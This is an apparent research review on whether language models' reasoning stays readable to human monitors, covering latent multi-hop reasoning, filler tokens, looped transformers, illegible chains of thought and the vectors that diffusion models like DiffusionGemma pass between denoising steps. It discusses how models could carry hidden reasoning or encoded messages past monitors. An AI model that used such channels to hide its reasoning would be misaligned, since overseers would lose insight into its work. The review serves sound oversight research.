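A correct answer doesn't prove that the model took both steps, because it may have memorized the combination or guessed. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) rules this out by fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without a chain of thought, the models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one. Greenblatt used only real facts, since models seem to handle facts from fine-tuning differently. The questions had so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. In some runs, the prompt also included a count from 1 to 300 as filler between the question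 and the answer.

| Model | Two steps | Two steps with filler | Three steps | Three steps with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, a much older model, scored 9.7% and 3.9%. No model did clearly better than chance on four steps. The Gemini figures are less certain because users cannot switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt used a workaround and counted an answer as wrong if any reasoning was returned with it, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

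Recalling facts seems to be harder for the models than chaining them. When Greenblatt put all the relevant facts into the prompt as lookup tables and repeated them, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-step and three-step question correctly and more than 75% of the four-step ones.

Models also do better on steps they can take in parallel than on steps they must take in sequence. Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time when asked to add two recalled numbers, such as the atomic number of uranium and Euler's age at death. It can recall both numbers at once and then add them. It was right only 7.3% of the time when asked to name the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, which adds a final step. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89% to 36%.

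### Why counting to 300 helps

Filler contains no information about the question, but each extra token gives the network another position at which to compute. Greenblatt had earlier seen the same effect in mathematics. On 907 fairly easy competition problems, counting to 300 raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%. Rows of dots, 300 words of dummy Latin and repeating the problem all worked about as well. Changing how the prompt described the filler made almost no difference, so the extra positions seem to be responsible. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did not benefit from filler on ordinary question-answering and mathematics tests. The first model in Greenblatt's tests to benefit measurably was Claude Opus 3, so the ability existed for some time before anyone noticed it.

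Filler is good evidence for the reply, since it shows an ordinary model doing useful parallel work behind text that contains no information about that work. But filler cannot make a calculation deeper, because a result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only as a written token, however much filler the prompt contains.

### How long a task can a model do without writing?

Researchers also measure unwritten reasoning by a model's time horizon without chain of thought, which is how long people take on tasks that the model gets right half the time. On a task suite called Think Fast, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes, with a confidence interval of 50 seconds to 62 minutes.

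GPT-6 Astra did too well for the suite to measure it properly. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026), it scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, and a direct fit to the short-answer tasks gave a horizon of 150 minutes with no upper limit. The researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to an hour. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes. One commenter objected that nobody knows whether Astra would fail every task longer than two hours, and thought the data supported only a lower bound of about 8 minutes.

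The UK AI Security Institute obtained a similar figure from competition mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the institute's results as 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate Astra's figure.

Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, tried to avoid this problem by making up new questions. This was an informal test of 24 prompts, with at least 20 attempts at each. One group of questions asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one after whom a particular city's airport is named, and each version of the question identifies the city less directly:

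| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but through Albert Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Astra can evidently do more than its predecessor, but its accuracy falls as the chain gets longer. Subramani puts its limit at about four or five steps when some of the facts are obscure, compared with two or three for Sol. People who knew the facts could answer these questions in less than two minutes, so a 30-minute horizon doesn't mean that Astra can do any reasoning that takes a person 30 minutes without writing out the steps. Some tasks take people a long time because they involve a lot of work that a network can do in parallel.

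### The baseline is changing

Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it writes each token. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent* (2026) puts the number of loops at three or four, a guess based on what OpenAI's chief scientist has said about Astra's depth. Subramani suspects that looping explains much of the improvement. Once the first loop has found Belgrade, the second can look up its airport in the same early layers. An ordinary network would already have passed those layers. OpenAI is confident that architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over what its chain of thought contains, and found that this control rose along with the ability to answer without written reasoning.

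In *OpenAI Astra looped transformers* (2026), Raschka points out that looping adds hidden computation just as extra ordinary layers do, and that a larger model could have the same effect. By this reasoning, 32 layers run twice are no worse for oversight than 64 layers run once. However, developers can increase the number of loops much more easily than the number of layers. The research model Huginn was trained with up to 32 loops and could then use 64. In *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. The largest looped model in the published research, with 20 billion parameters, uses only two loops, which is some evidence that large numbers of loops aren't worthwhile.

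Even the reasoning that autoregressive models write down is sometimes hard to read. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) covers 14 models. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave a coherent answer. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Cutting the reasoning off where it became illegible reduced accuracy by 53%, so the illegible passages probably contributed to the answers.

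These findings seem to conflict with the near-perfect legibility scores that Emmons and colleagues gave R1 and four other models. This may be partly because they graded only problems that the models had solved, whereas the later experiments found that reasoning became less legible as problems got harder. Legibility may therefore be worst on the problems where a reader most needs help.

The UK AI Security Institute's newer assessment of Astra is more moderate. Astra writes in a more compressed style than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 and uses more unclear phrases, though a reader can generally follow it. The institute expects context to clear up some of these. It also has preliminary evidence that Astra's writing becomes less legible in the later turns of long tasks.

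The harder autoregressive models already are to read, the less likely it is that switching to diffusion would make oversight much harder. But diffusion models may well have the same problems. Each denoising step is a forward pass, so a network that learns to do more in one pass can do more in every step. DiffusionGemma is also trained with reinforcement learning, the suspected cause of the illegible text.

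### Scratch space after the answer

Diffusion models have their own version of filler. Many start with a fixed number of blanks, and if the answer is shorter, they fill the remaining positions with end-of-sequence tokens, which mark the end of the text. Users normally don't see these tokens. In *Diffusion LLMs can think EoS-by-EoS*, Breckner and Schuster (2026) investigated whether models use these positions as a scratchpad.

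The experiments tested three masked diffusion models, LLaDA1.5, Dream-v0 and LLaDA2.0-mini, with between 7 and 16 billion parameters. The models had to add two to six numbers, solve 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, and list the contents of one box after reading a story about objects moving between boxes. The prompts told them to answer without writing out any reasoning.

Accuracy generally rose as Breckner and Schuster increased the response length from 20 tokens to 80, even though the answer fit in 20 and the models wrote no more words. On the box stories, eight extra tokens let LLaDA1.5 track about two more moves. But longer responses also had more denoising steps, which could have caused the improvement, so in a second experiment Breckner and Schuster fixed the number of blanks and steps and placed between 1 and 128 end-of-sequence tokens after the blanks.

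The effect was now smaller and less regular. On Sudoku, increasing the extra tokens from 1 to 128 improved LLaDA1.5's accuracy by 10% and Dream's by 3%. On the box stories, both models improved sharply from 1 extra token to 2, then hardly at all. LLaDA2.0 gained almost nothing, and with 128 extra tokens it stopped producing words. Its developers had trained it to write block by block without looking at later blocks, so it probably never learned to use positions beyond the answer.

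The best evidence comes from swapping vectors inside the network. Breckner and Schuster ran LLaDA1.5 and Dream on one problem, then replaced the vectors at 16 end-of-sequence positions with those from a different problem. For sums, the other problem had plus and minus signs exchanged. After the swap, the largest share of LLaDA1.5's outputs matched the answer to the other sum, although the swap should have made little difference if these positions held only padding. Most of Dream's outputs matched neither answer, but more of the rest matched the other sum's answer than the original's. On the box stories, both models more often listed the contents of the box from the other question.

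LLaDA1.5 and Dream can therefore do relevant computation at positions that appear empty. This resembles an autoregressive model's use of filler, except that filler must come before an autoregressive model's answer to influence it, while a diffusion model can use positions after the answer. LLaDA1.5 and Dream also don't need anyone to add a suspicious-looking count to the prompt. Breckner and Schuster think the models learned to do this in normal training, from examples with the same kind of padding.

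Still, the scratchpad does not by itself let a model reason for longer. In plain masked diffusion, the network discards its internal vectors after each step and computes new ones from the tokens. The extra positions add room for computation within a step, just as filler tokens do within a forward pass.

### More room or more steps

The reply that autoregressive models already reason out of sight works well for parallel computation, which researchers call width, but less well for sequential computation, or depth. An autoregressive model has to write a token after each forward pass, whereas a diffusion model runs many passes before any text is final.

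Existing measurements suggest that depth matters more than added positions. In Greenblatt's mathematics tests, filler and repetition lengthened the time horizon by a factor of about 1.3 at most. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent* reports an estimate that a model with 1.3 times as many layers has twice the horizon. That estimate comes from comparing open models that also differ in other ways, and the researchers are not confident in the exact number. Running the same layers repeatedly probably also helps less than adding new ones. Still, a design that multiplies depth deserves more suspicion than one that only adds positions.

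### What denoising steps add in theory

Svete and Sabharwal (2025), in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, worked out mathematically what these extra steps can achieve. They compared masked diffusion models with padded looped transformers, which are idealized networks that gain width by adding blank positions to the input (padding) and depth by running their layers repeatedly (looping). They proved that the two can solve exactly the same problems, provided that the padding grows only polynomially with the length of the input. The positions in the diffusion model's response serve as padding, and its denoising steps serve as loops.

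The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The network stores each number with a fixed number of bits, and its vectors grow with the logarithm of the input length, which is just enough to tell positions apart.
- A planner, itself a transformer, chooses which positions to fill at each step.
- The planner can also reopen positions that the model has already filled, which the plain form of masked diffusion does not allow.

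The advantage depends on the planner choosing easy parts first, so that the model can use them for the harder ones. If the sampler instead picked positions at random and the model always predicted the correct probabilities, the position for the final answer might come up first, so the model would have to be able to work out the answer in a single pass. Svete and Sabharwal show that such a model can do no more than one forward pass can. Samplers that keep the most confident predictions do something similar to the planner, though less reliably.

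A diffusion model can work out in ten steps whether a row of 1,024 zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, while a chain of thought that keeps a running tally takes 1,024 steps. In its first step, the diffusion model can divide the row into 512 pairs and write down whether each pair contains an odd number of ones. It combines those results into 256 in the second step and 128 in the third, and reaches the answer in the tenth.

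This is an example of a regular language, a pattern that a machine with a small, fixed memory can recognize by reading the input once. Masked diffusion can recognize any regular language in a number of steps proportional to log N, where N is the input length, and Svete and Sabharwal prove that chain of thought cannot match this efficiency. More generally, with about (log N)ᵈ steps and a polynomial amount of space, masked diffusion solves exactly the problems in the class ACᵈ, which circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a depth of about (log N)ᵈ. If the number of steps doesn't grow with the input, the model is no more powerful than a single forward pass and cannot solve the odd-or-even problem for rows of every length.

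The saving applies only to problems that a model can split into parts. Masked diffusion can also solve everything that chain of thought can, but it may have to imitate the chain one token at a time. Combining 256 items in pairs takes eight rounds, so DiffusionGemma's usual 12 to 16 steps per canvas might be enough for that, but not for 256 operations that each depend on the one before. Such a long sequential calculation would have to continue across several canvases, with finished text between them. This estimate is rough because the theorem ignores constant factors and DiffusionGemma is not a masked model. The theorem also concerns what some setting of the network's weights could compute, and training may never find that setting.

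Two models that can solve the same problems may also differ greatly in readability. A looped transformer passes vectors from one loop to the next, whereas the masked models in the proof pass tokens. Svete and Sabharwal found that passing tokens limits how much information gets through, so a masked model needs extra space in its output to write down intermediate results. In the odd-or-even example, anyone who had saved the draft could see the 512 partial results on the canvas. Some designs give up part of this readability. *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a masked model that also loops its middle layers within each denoising step, so it can refine its vectors several times before committing to any tokens.

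Autoregressive models also compute in parallel and in vectors, so the argument that diffusion is dangerous for that reason fails. The reply also weakens the premise that long reasoning in autoregressive models has to pass through text, because Astra, without writing anything, can do some tasks that would take a person 15 minutes or more. But denoising still adds serial steps that the finished text omits. If nobody can read what passes between DiffusionGemma's steps, its hidden computation is normally eight to ten times as deep as Gemma 4's. An autoregressive model that ran all its layers ten times before each token would lose as much readability, and it would produce no drafts to save.

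## Does only readable text pass between denoising steps?

A second reply in defence of diffusion models addresses the extra serial steps. In plain masked diffusion, each denoising step receives only a partly filled text from the step before. Saving these drafts lets a reader see everything that passes between steps, so no hidden stretch of computation is longer than one forward pass.

In plain masked diffusion, only readable text passes between denoising steps, but many recent designs also pass on vectors. DiffusionGemma is one of them, and researchers have tested removing most of the information from its vectors.

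### Reading a partly filled canvas

Suppose a model has to work out the price of three tickets at 14 euros each and three meals at 9 euros each. It might fill its canvas like this:

| After step | Draft |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × □ = □ , 3 × □ = □ , total □ |
| 2 | 3 × 14 = □ , 3 × 9 = □ , total □ |
| 3 | 3 × 14 = 42 , 3 × 9 = 27 , total □ |
| 4 | 3 × 14 = 42 , 3 × 9 = 27 , total 69 |

During step 2, the network may already have given "69" a probability of 40% at the last position. The sampler left that position blank, so the prediction is lost, and step 3 has to start from the words and blanks in the second row. In symbols,

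p(next draft | prompt, all earlier drafts and predictions) = p(next draft | prompt, current draft).

*Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes it as a defining property of masked diffusion that tokens never change once they are filled in. Each draft is therefore the finished text with some words blanked out, so a person who reads only the finished text sees every word that passed between steps, but not the order in which the words were filled in.

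A developer can save that order in very little space. With 256 positions and at most 16 steps, recording the step at which each token appeared takes four bits per token, or 128 bytes for the whole canvas. This record is not enough for samplers that can blank out or replace earlier choices, because a word can appear in one draft and vanish from the next. Their developers have to save each draft in full, or at least every change.

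The reply also holds only if the words in the drafts mean what they seem to mean. Plain masked diffusion has some protection against words taking on hidden meanings during training. Networks learn by backpropagation, which traces an error backwards through the computation and adjusts whatever contributed to it. This works through quantities that can change by tiny amounts, but choosing a token is all or nothing, so the error signal ordinarily stops there.

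Sheffield and colleagues think blocking the training signal between steps is important enough to be a separate condition for counting a state as readable. Otherwise, training would nudge the state passed to a later step in whatever direction helped that step, whether or not the result meant anything to a person. Reinforcement learning can also change how a model uses words, but they worry about it less because it mostly searches among outputs that still resemble the text the model first learned from.

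### Why newer designs pass on more than text

Because only text is passed on, the "69" is lost and step 3 has to repeat work from step 2. *Loopholing Discrete Diffusion* (Jo, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) calls this loss the "sampling wall". Suppose a position has two candidates, and the model gives the second a probability of 51% in one case and 80% in another. If the sampler picks the second both times, the next step receives the same text, with no record of whether the choice was a near tie or a clear preference. Jo and colleagues suspect this is why some denoising steps change nothing and others undo each other's work.

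Passing on predictions also helps positions to agree. If each position receives the previous predictions for its neighbours, the model can settle on one way to split 17 × 6 before the sampler fixes any token, instead of mixing two into "60 + 51". *PreDiff-LM* (2026) describes a masked diffusion model that passes on predictions in this way. When half the tokens were blank, the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts the missing text, was 69 with the passed-on predictions and 214 without them.

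Designers have found several ways to pass more than tokens between steps. In *Soft-Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Hersche, Moor-Smith and colleagues (2025) replace each remaining blank with a blend of the blank's own embedding and those of the most likely tokens. The blank's share of the blend shrinks as the prediction becomes more confident. Fine-tuning two existing 7-billion-parameter models to use these blends improved their programming scores, especially with few steps.

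Residual Context Diffusion, published in January 2026, weights the blend the other way. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models*, compute the input at a blank position as

input = (1 − α) · e(blank) + α · Σᵥ p(v) · e(v), with α = H / log V,

where the sum is the same kind of mixture as DiffusionGemma's self-conditioning vector, H is the entropy of the previous prediction and V the size of the vocabulary. If the model gives three candidates probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, H is about 0.9. With a vocabulary as large as DiffusionGemma's, log V is about 12.5, so α is 0.07 and the input is still 93% blank. As the model becomes less certain, α rises. The passed-on prediction therefore has the most weight where it mixes the most candidates, which is also where a person would find it hardest to read.

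On AIME 2024 problems, the new version of an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote in blocks of 64 tokens reached 18.8% accuracy, compared with 7.1% for the plain version. Training the plain version for 60% longer raised its accuracy only to 9.0%, so a lack of training doesn't explain the difference. On the hardest tasks, the new version could also match the plain version's best accuracy with up to four or five times fewer steps.

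Jo and colleagues' method, Loopholing, is the hardest of these to read. At each position, it passes the next denoising step the network's last internal vector, which the output layer uses to compute token probabilities. A reader can apply the output layer to see which tokens the vector makes most likely, but the vector may also contain information that doesn't affect those probabilities. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, the method raised accuracy from 45% to 56.3%.

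For now, developers who convert an existing model have a practical reason to prefer mixtures of embeddings over raw internal vectors. Hu and colleagues used the same short training run to add each method to a 4-billion-parameter model. The model with mixtures correctly answered 86% of a set of school mathematics problems, while the one with Loopholing, which passes raw internal vectors, produced no coherent text. Hu and colleagues think the internal vectors were so much larger than the embeddings that they overwhelmed the rest of the input.

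Adding mixtures to a finished model takes little work. Cardei, Ta and Fioretto (2026), in *Simple Self-Conditioning Adaptation for Masked Diffusion Models*, did so with a small change to the network and some further training, and the adapted model needs no extra forward passes when it generates text. The perplexity of its text, as scored by another model, fell from 42.9 to 23.7. An auditor therefore can't infer from the words "masked diffusion" in a model's description that only tokens pass between its steps.

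During training, Cardei and colleagues' network makes a prediction, then receives it as input and makes a better one. They block the error signal from travelling back from the second prediction into the first. This precaution matters for readability because without it, the network could learn to use the first prediction as a private code that helps the second pass. The prediction would still look like a list of words with probabilities, but it would not be the network's actual estimate of the text.

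Jo and colleagues also block the signal, and Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by taking the first prediction from a separate, frozen model. Both give cost as a main reason, because training through a whole chain of denoising steps takes a lot of memory. The protection is therefore partly a side effect of saving money, and developers might drop it if such training became affordable.

### How much a vector can carry

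Choosing one of DiffusionGemma's 262,000 or so tokens conveys at most log₂ 262,000, or 18 bits. The model's embeddings take up 740 million parameters in total, which works out at about 2,800 numbers per token. The self-conditioning vector at each position has the same length. If each number takes 16 bits, a common format, the capacities compare as follows:

| Passed on at each position | Bits |
|---|---|
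| One token | 18 |
| Eight tokens and their probabilities | about 270 |
| A full vector | about 45,000 |

Over a canvas of 256 positions, the tokens can carry at most 4,600 bits from one step to the next, and the vectors at most about 11.5 million. A network can't use anything close to a vector's full capacity, because small changes to the numbers barely affect what it computes. DiffusionGemma's vectors are also weighted averages of token embeddings, which rules out most possible combinations of numbers. But even a small fraction of a vector's 45,000 bits would be far more than a token can hold, so experiments are needed to measure how much the model uses.

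### Cutting DiffusionGemma's vectors down

Engels and colleagues removed most of the information from the vectors and tested whether the model got worse. In one version, they kept only the eight most probable tokens at each position, and in another, only tokens with a probability above 3%. The kept tokens retained their exact probabilities, and all the others shared the remaining probability equally.

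For example, suppose the model gives "102" a probability of 0.6, "112" 0.3 and "92" 0.08, and scatters the last 0.02 unevenly over thousands of other tokens. The 3% cut keeps the three largest probabilities and spreads the 0.02 evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. If the model had stored a message in the pattern of the small probabilities, the cut would erase it.

Engels and colleagues did this at every position and every denoising step, on tests of programming, competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and let the model write out its reasoning. With either cut, the model performed about as well as it did unmodified, though harsher cuts tended to reduce performance. They point out that the test may exaggerate the value of what they removed, because the model was never trained on such an evenly spread remainder.

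This is good evidence that the model doesn't need the unreadable part of its vectors for ordinary hard problems. By the capacity estimate above, keeping eight tokens removes more than 99% of what a vector could hold. The 3% cut allows at most 33 tokens per position and usually leaves only a few. A developer could also make the cut permanent, so that the model could not use the small probabilities. A monitor that received the canvas and the remaining candidates with their probabilities would then have everything that passed between steps.

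### Are the remaining tokens readable?

A list of words is little help to a reader if the words have no visible connection to the text. Engels and colleagues therefore ran the model on 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. They let it write up to four canvases per prompt, used all 48 steps on each, and sorted the likely tokens from every step into five groups:

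1. The token is the one that finally appears at that position.
2. It finally appears within ten positions to either side.
3. It is close in meaning to the final token at that position.
4. It is close in meaning to a final token nearby.
5. None of these applies.

A token counted as "close in meaning" if it was one of the 50 nearest neighbours among the token embeddings of another Gemma model. Even in the earliest steps, more than 85% of the tokens above 3% fell into one of the first four groups. These tokens were mostly guesses at the final text, sometimes in slightly the wrong position.

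Random tokens would rarely meet the criteria. Each of the 21 positions has one final token and 50 neighbours, so at most about 1,070 of the 262,000 tokens can qualify, or 0.4%. Common tokens such as "the" or a comma would match by chance much more often, which probably inflates the 85% somewhat.

Many tokens in the top-eight set fitted none of the first four groups, particularly in late steps, when the model is often almost certain of one token and the other seven are arbitrary. Engels and colleagues call these unclassified tokens a concern because they can't rule out hidden reasoning in them. However, the 3% cut removes nearly all of them with no measurable harm, so the model evidently doesn't need them on the benchmarks.

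About a tenth of the tokens above 3% in the early steps remain unexplained. *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* (2026), the audit team's own summary, suggests that these may be guesses at another phrasing of the sentence, or readable intermediate results that the model later replaces. A monitor would want to see intermediate results, so these tokens deserve attention even though there are few of them.

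A token in the first four groups can matter to a monitor too. If a draft has "delete" where the finished text has "keep", the two words may well be neighbours in the embedding space, so the draft would count as close in meaning. The sorting shows that someone who saved the candidates could usually make sense of them, but not that they could learn the same things from the finished text alone. The prompts were also everyday requests, whereas the cuts were tested on hard problems, where the candidates may be harder to interpret.

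### One candidate is nearly enough

In August 2026, other researchers looked into why harsher cuts had reduced performance. When they kept only the top few candidates, the model often repeated the same token until it ran out of space. Those runs lowered its score because they never reached an answer, so the drop didn't mean that the missing candidates contained part of the solution.

The researchers then used a gentler sampler. They raised the maximum number of steps from 48 to 96, started and ended at higher temperatures, and cut the entropy budget from 0.1 to 0.02, so that the sampler accepted fewer uncertain tokens in each step. With these settings, the loops mostly disappeared, and the model did nearly as well with only the most probable token at each position. A person could then read the state between two steps as two lines of text, the canvas and the model's best guesses.

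Cutting down the vectors probably gave the finished model an unfamiliar input and brought back a fault its developers had seen before. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, when an earlier version of the model had only 48 steps, it often began with sound reasoning and then collapsed into repetition. The second stage of training fixed this.

But the gentler sampler loses much of the speed that makes diffusion attractive. Its extra steps may let the model recompute what it would otherwise have received from the previous step. Consistent with this, Hersche and colleagues found that their blends helped most when there were few steps. Single candidates may therefore be enough for a slow diffusion model but too few for one running at full speed. At the normal limit of 48 steps, it is safer to conclude that a short list of candidates is enough.

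### When the model uses a runner-up

The same researchers looked for tasks in which the lower-ranked candidates do matter. In one, they asked DiffusionGemma to pick a capital letter between A and W, write it down, and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. The model usually answered "G, J", but before settling on G it also gave some probability to other starting letters.

The researchers paused denoising partway through and raised the probability of H at the first position, while keeping G the most likely letter. One step later, the model's most likely letter at the second position had changed from J to K, which is three places after H. Someone who saw only the most likely letter at the first position would have seen G throughout and had no explanation for the K. When the researchers tried other letters, the added probability again mainly raised the probability of the letter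 three places later. When they added probability to several letters at once, all the matching answers became more likely together more often than chance would predict.

This is parallel reasoning of the kind that critics of vectors worry about, though a very simple one. The researchers suggest that the network may represent the letters as points on a circle, so that moving three places is a rotation. Rotation is a linear operation, which means that it acts on each part of a mixture separately. If R stands for the rotation, then

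R(0.6 · e(G) + 0.4 · e(H)) = 0.6 · e(J) + 0.4 · e(K).

The network can thus shift every candidate in one operation, without choosing between them. A single shift can't do multiplication, because tripling a letter's place in the alphabet moves each letter by a different amount. The researchers found no significant effect with multiplication or absolute values, and they couldn't easily find other calculations that the model ran on several candidates at once.

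In the letter task, the researchers added the extra candidates themselves, but they also found a case in which the model used a runner-up without their intervention. When asked for a word-level palindrome, a sentence whose words read the same in both directions, the model first drafted "All leaves fall when leaves fall all". This isn't a palindrome, because the second "leaves" and "fall" are in the wrong order. After a few steps, the draft changed to a correct palindrome, "All for one and one for all".

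The second sentence had started with almost no probability and gained it while the first was still in the lead. The researchers could prevent the switch by removing the second sentence's words from the predictions partway through. The model had therefore been building up the second sentence among its lower-ranked candidates before it replaced the first in the draft. A monitor could have followed this rise by reading a longer list of candidates, but would have noticed the new sentence late if it read only the top ones.

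In both experiments, DiffusionGemma used information that a single token per position would leave out, but neither experiment found anything that a person couldn't read. The results also suggest that the candidates have their ordinary meanings, because adding H produced K, as it should if the network treats that part of the vector as the letter H. This weakens Sheffield and colleagues' objection that a sum of embeddings has no clear counterpart in language, at least for this model and this simple task.

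### How far the result can be trusted

The benchmark results are averages, which can hide rare cases. If a model answers 70% of 200 questions correctly, chance alone can easily move its score by three points. If 1% of the questions depended entirely on the low-probability tokens, the cut would lower the score by about one point at most, too little to distinguish from chance. Oversight is largely about rare events, and a model that concealed its reasoning only in rare cases of misbehavior would pass this test. Engels and colleagues list the search for problems where the cut fails as open work. The letter and palindrome experiments are a start, but the researchers chose tasks in which they expected several candidates to compete, so the results don't show how common such cases are.

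Readable words can also carry an unreadable meaning. Sheffield and colleagues describe an extreme case in which developers train a model to encode its internal vectors as ordinary-looking text and decode them at the next step. They also warn that a model with readable states could learn to hide messages in its text by imitating another model whose states are unreadable. Rounding a vector to its nearest token doesn't solve the problem either, since the token might then stand for a combination of possibilities instead of the next word in the sentence. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of mistake is more likely when labelling a converted vector "interpretable" than when reading an ordinary chain of thought.

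Nothing in the experiments suggests that DiffusionGemma uses such a code. A developer could look for one by replacing the candidates with synonyms between steps. If the network relies on the ordinary meanings of the words, its answers should change little.

The most serious limit of these tests is that they all concern one model with an unusual history. DiffusionGemma was made by briefly retraining Gemma 4, which had already learned to reason in text. In the August experiments, simple classifiers trained to detect concepts in Gemma 4's internal vectors mostly still worked on DiffusionGemma, so it evidently kept much of the way Gemma 4 represents concepts. DiffusionGemma may pass readable guesses between steps because it wasn't retrained long enough to develop another way of passing information.

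Training for speed may also have helped. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* reports that the second stage lowered the entropy of the model's predictions. A low-entropy prediction produces a vector close to a single token's ordinary embedding. If this is why a few candidates suffice, faster models could be easier to read in this respect. But making each vector carry more information also helps a model more when it has fewer steps, and nobody has tested which effect is stronger.

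Converting an existing autoregressive model is at least common. The same report describes it as standard practice, because training a large diffusion model from scratch costs so much. The DiffusionGemma result may therefore hold for other models made the same way. It is much weaker evidence about models that pass on raw internal vectors, as in Loopholing, or that use fully continuous diffusion. Engels and colleagues stress that DiffusionGemma's design pulls its vectors towards token embeddings, and that a different design or a large amount of reinforcement learning could make the vectors much more opaque.

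Some evidence also suggests that other models depend more on their lower-ranked candidates. When Hu and colleagues passed along only the most probable token in a test of Residual Context Diffusion, accuracy fell severely. The comparison with DiffusionGemma is rough, because in that test a small model supplied predictions to a larger one and neither had been through the method's training. The result is still a reason to repeat the DiffusionGemma tests on each new design.

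For DiffusionGemma, the experiments favour the lower estimate of opaque serial depth, 1.1 times that of Gemma 4, provided that someone saves the leading candidates as well as the canvas. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* goes further and cites the audit as evidence that the model keeps its "algorithmic transparency". The audit team uses that term for whether a reader can reconstruct how the model reached its answer. The experiments with the vectors support variable transparency, which the team defines separately as whether each intermediate state makes sense by itself. The team's summary rates DiffusionGemma below comparable autoregressive models on algorithmic transparency, because a reader who understands every draft may still not know which words led to which.

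## Does the finished text show how the answer was reached?

A masked diffusion model could reach the line "17 × 6 = 60 + 42 = 102" in at least two ways:

| After step | Working first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 × 6 = □ + □ = □ | 17 × 6 = □ □ □ = 102 |
| 2 | 17 × 6 = 60 + 42 = □ | 17 × 6 = 60 + □ = 102 |
| 3 | 17 × 6 = 60 + 42 = 102 | 17 × 6 = 60 + 42 = 102 |

A model that writes its working first can calculate 17 × 6 by adding 60 (10 × 6) and 42 (7 × 6). If it has already fixed the answer as 102, it can get the 42 by subtracting 60 from 102 instead. Subtraction will make any answer look justified. If the model had fixed the answer as 112, it could have written "60 + 52 = 112", where the addition is correct but 7 × 6 is not 52.

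Saved drafts would show which of these two histories occurred, but they wouldn't fully explain either one. If 102 appears in the first step, the network may have recalled it, or it may have added 60 and 42 within its layers before writing the sum. If it did the addition, the written working is accurate even though it appears after 102. If 102 appears last, the network may have ranked it highest from the start, but with too low a probability for the sampler to keep it.

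We would need an experiment to find out whether the answer depended on the working, such as changing "42" to "43" in the second draft of the working-first history and letting the model continue. An answer of 103 would mean the model used the number on the canvas, while 102 would suggest it got the answer some other way.

Autoregressive text has fewer possible links between tokens than diffusion text. A text of 256 tokens contains 32,640 pairs of tokens, and in each pair only the earlier token can have influenced the later one. On a diffusion model's canvas of the same length, every position can draw on all 256 positions of the previous draft, which makes 65,536 possible links from one step to the next and nearly a million over 16 steps. Most of these links probably matter very little, but a reader can't tell from the finished text alone which ones do matter.

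### What happened inside four canvases

Engels and colleagues followed DiffusionGemma's predictions step by step on individual prompts. In one, they asked the model how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, and told it to state its answer before its reasoning. At step 4, its leading answer was 9, with moderate confidence. Over the next three steps, it filled in the reasoning below the answer, including the square roots of 400 and 800, and changed the answer to 8 with much higher confidence.

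The square roots of the two limits are 20 and about 28.3, so eight squares lie strictly between the limits, those of 21 to 28. Including 400 would give nine, so the first guess may have been a boundary error that the working corrected. Nobody altered the working to see whether the answer would change, so the timing only suggests that the working caused the final answer.

In other runs, the model didn't correct itself. It committed to an early answer before the reasoning had settled, often when a different answer would have used a different number of tokens and so shifted all the text after it.

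On the same prompt, the model held two candidate sentences at once. At step 3, it gave roughly equal probability to a version with a one-digit answer and a version with a two-digit answer, in which the following text was shifted one position later to make room for the second digit. The leading two-digit answer was 12. By step 4, only the one-digit version remained, so the model had passed through both 12 and 9 before it reached 8.

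Engels and colleagues find this somewhat concerning, because a list of likely tokens at each position doesn't show which tokens belong together. In the squares example, the competing versions differed mainly in spacing. The audit found no convincing case of two sentences with quite different meanings, but the later palindrome experiment did.

The model also wrote code out of order. When Engels and colleagues asked for a Python function that finds a particular stretch of a list, the model first wrote the function's name and the markers around the code, then the central loop, and only then the variables and comments above the loop. This pattern recurred across many coding prompts. Someone reading the finished code might take a comment for the plan behind the next lines, when the model wrote it to describe code that was already there. The comment may still be accurate, but it is poor evidence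 of why the model chose that approach.

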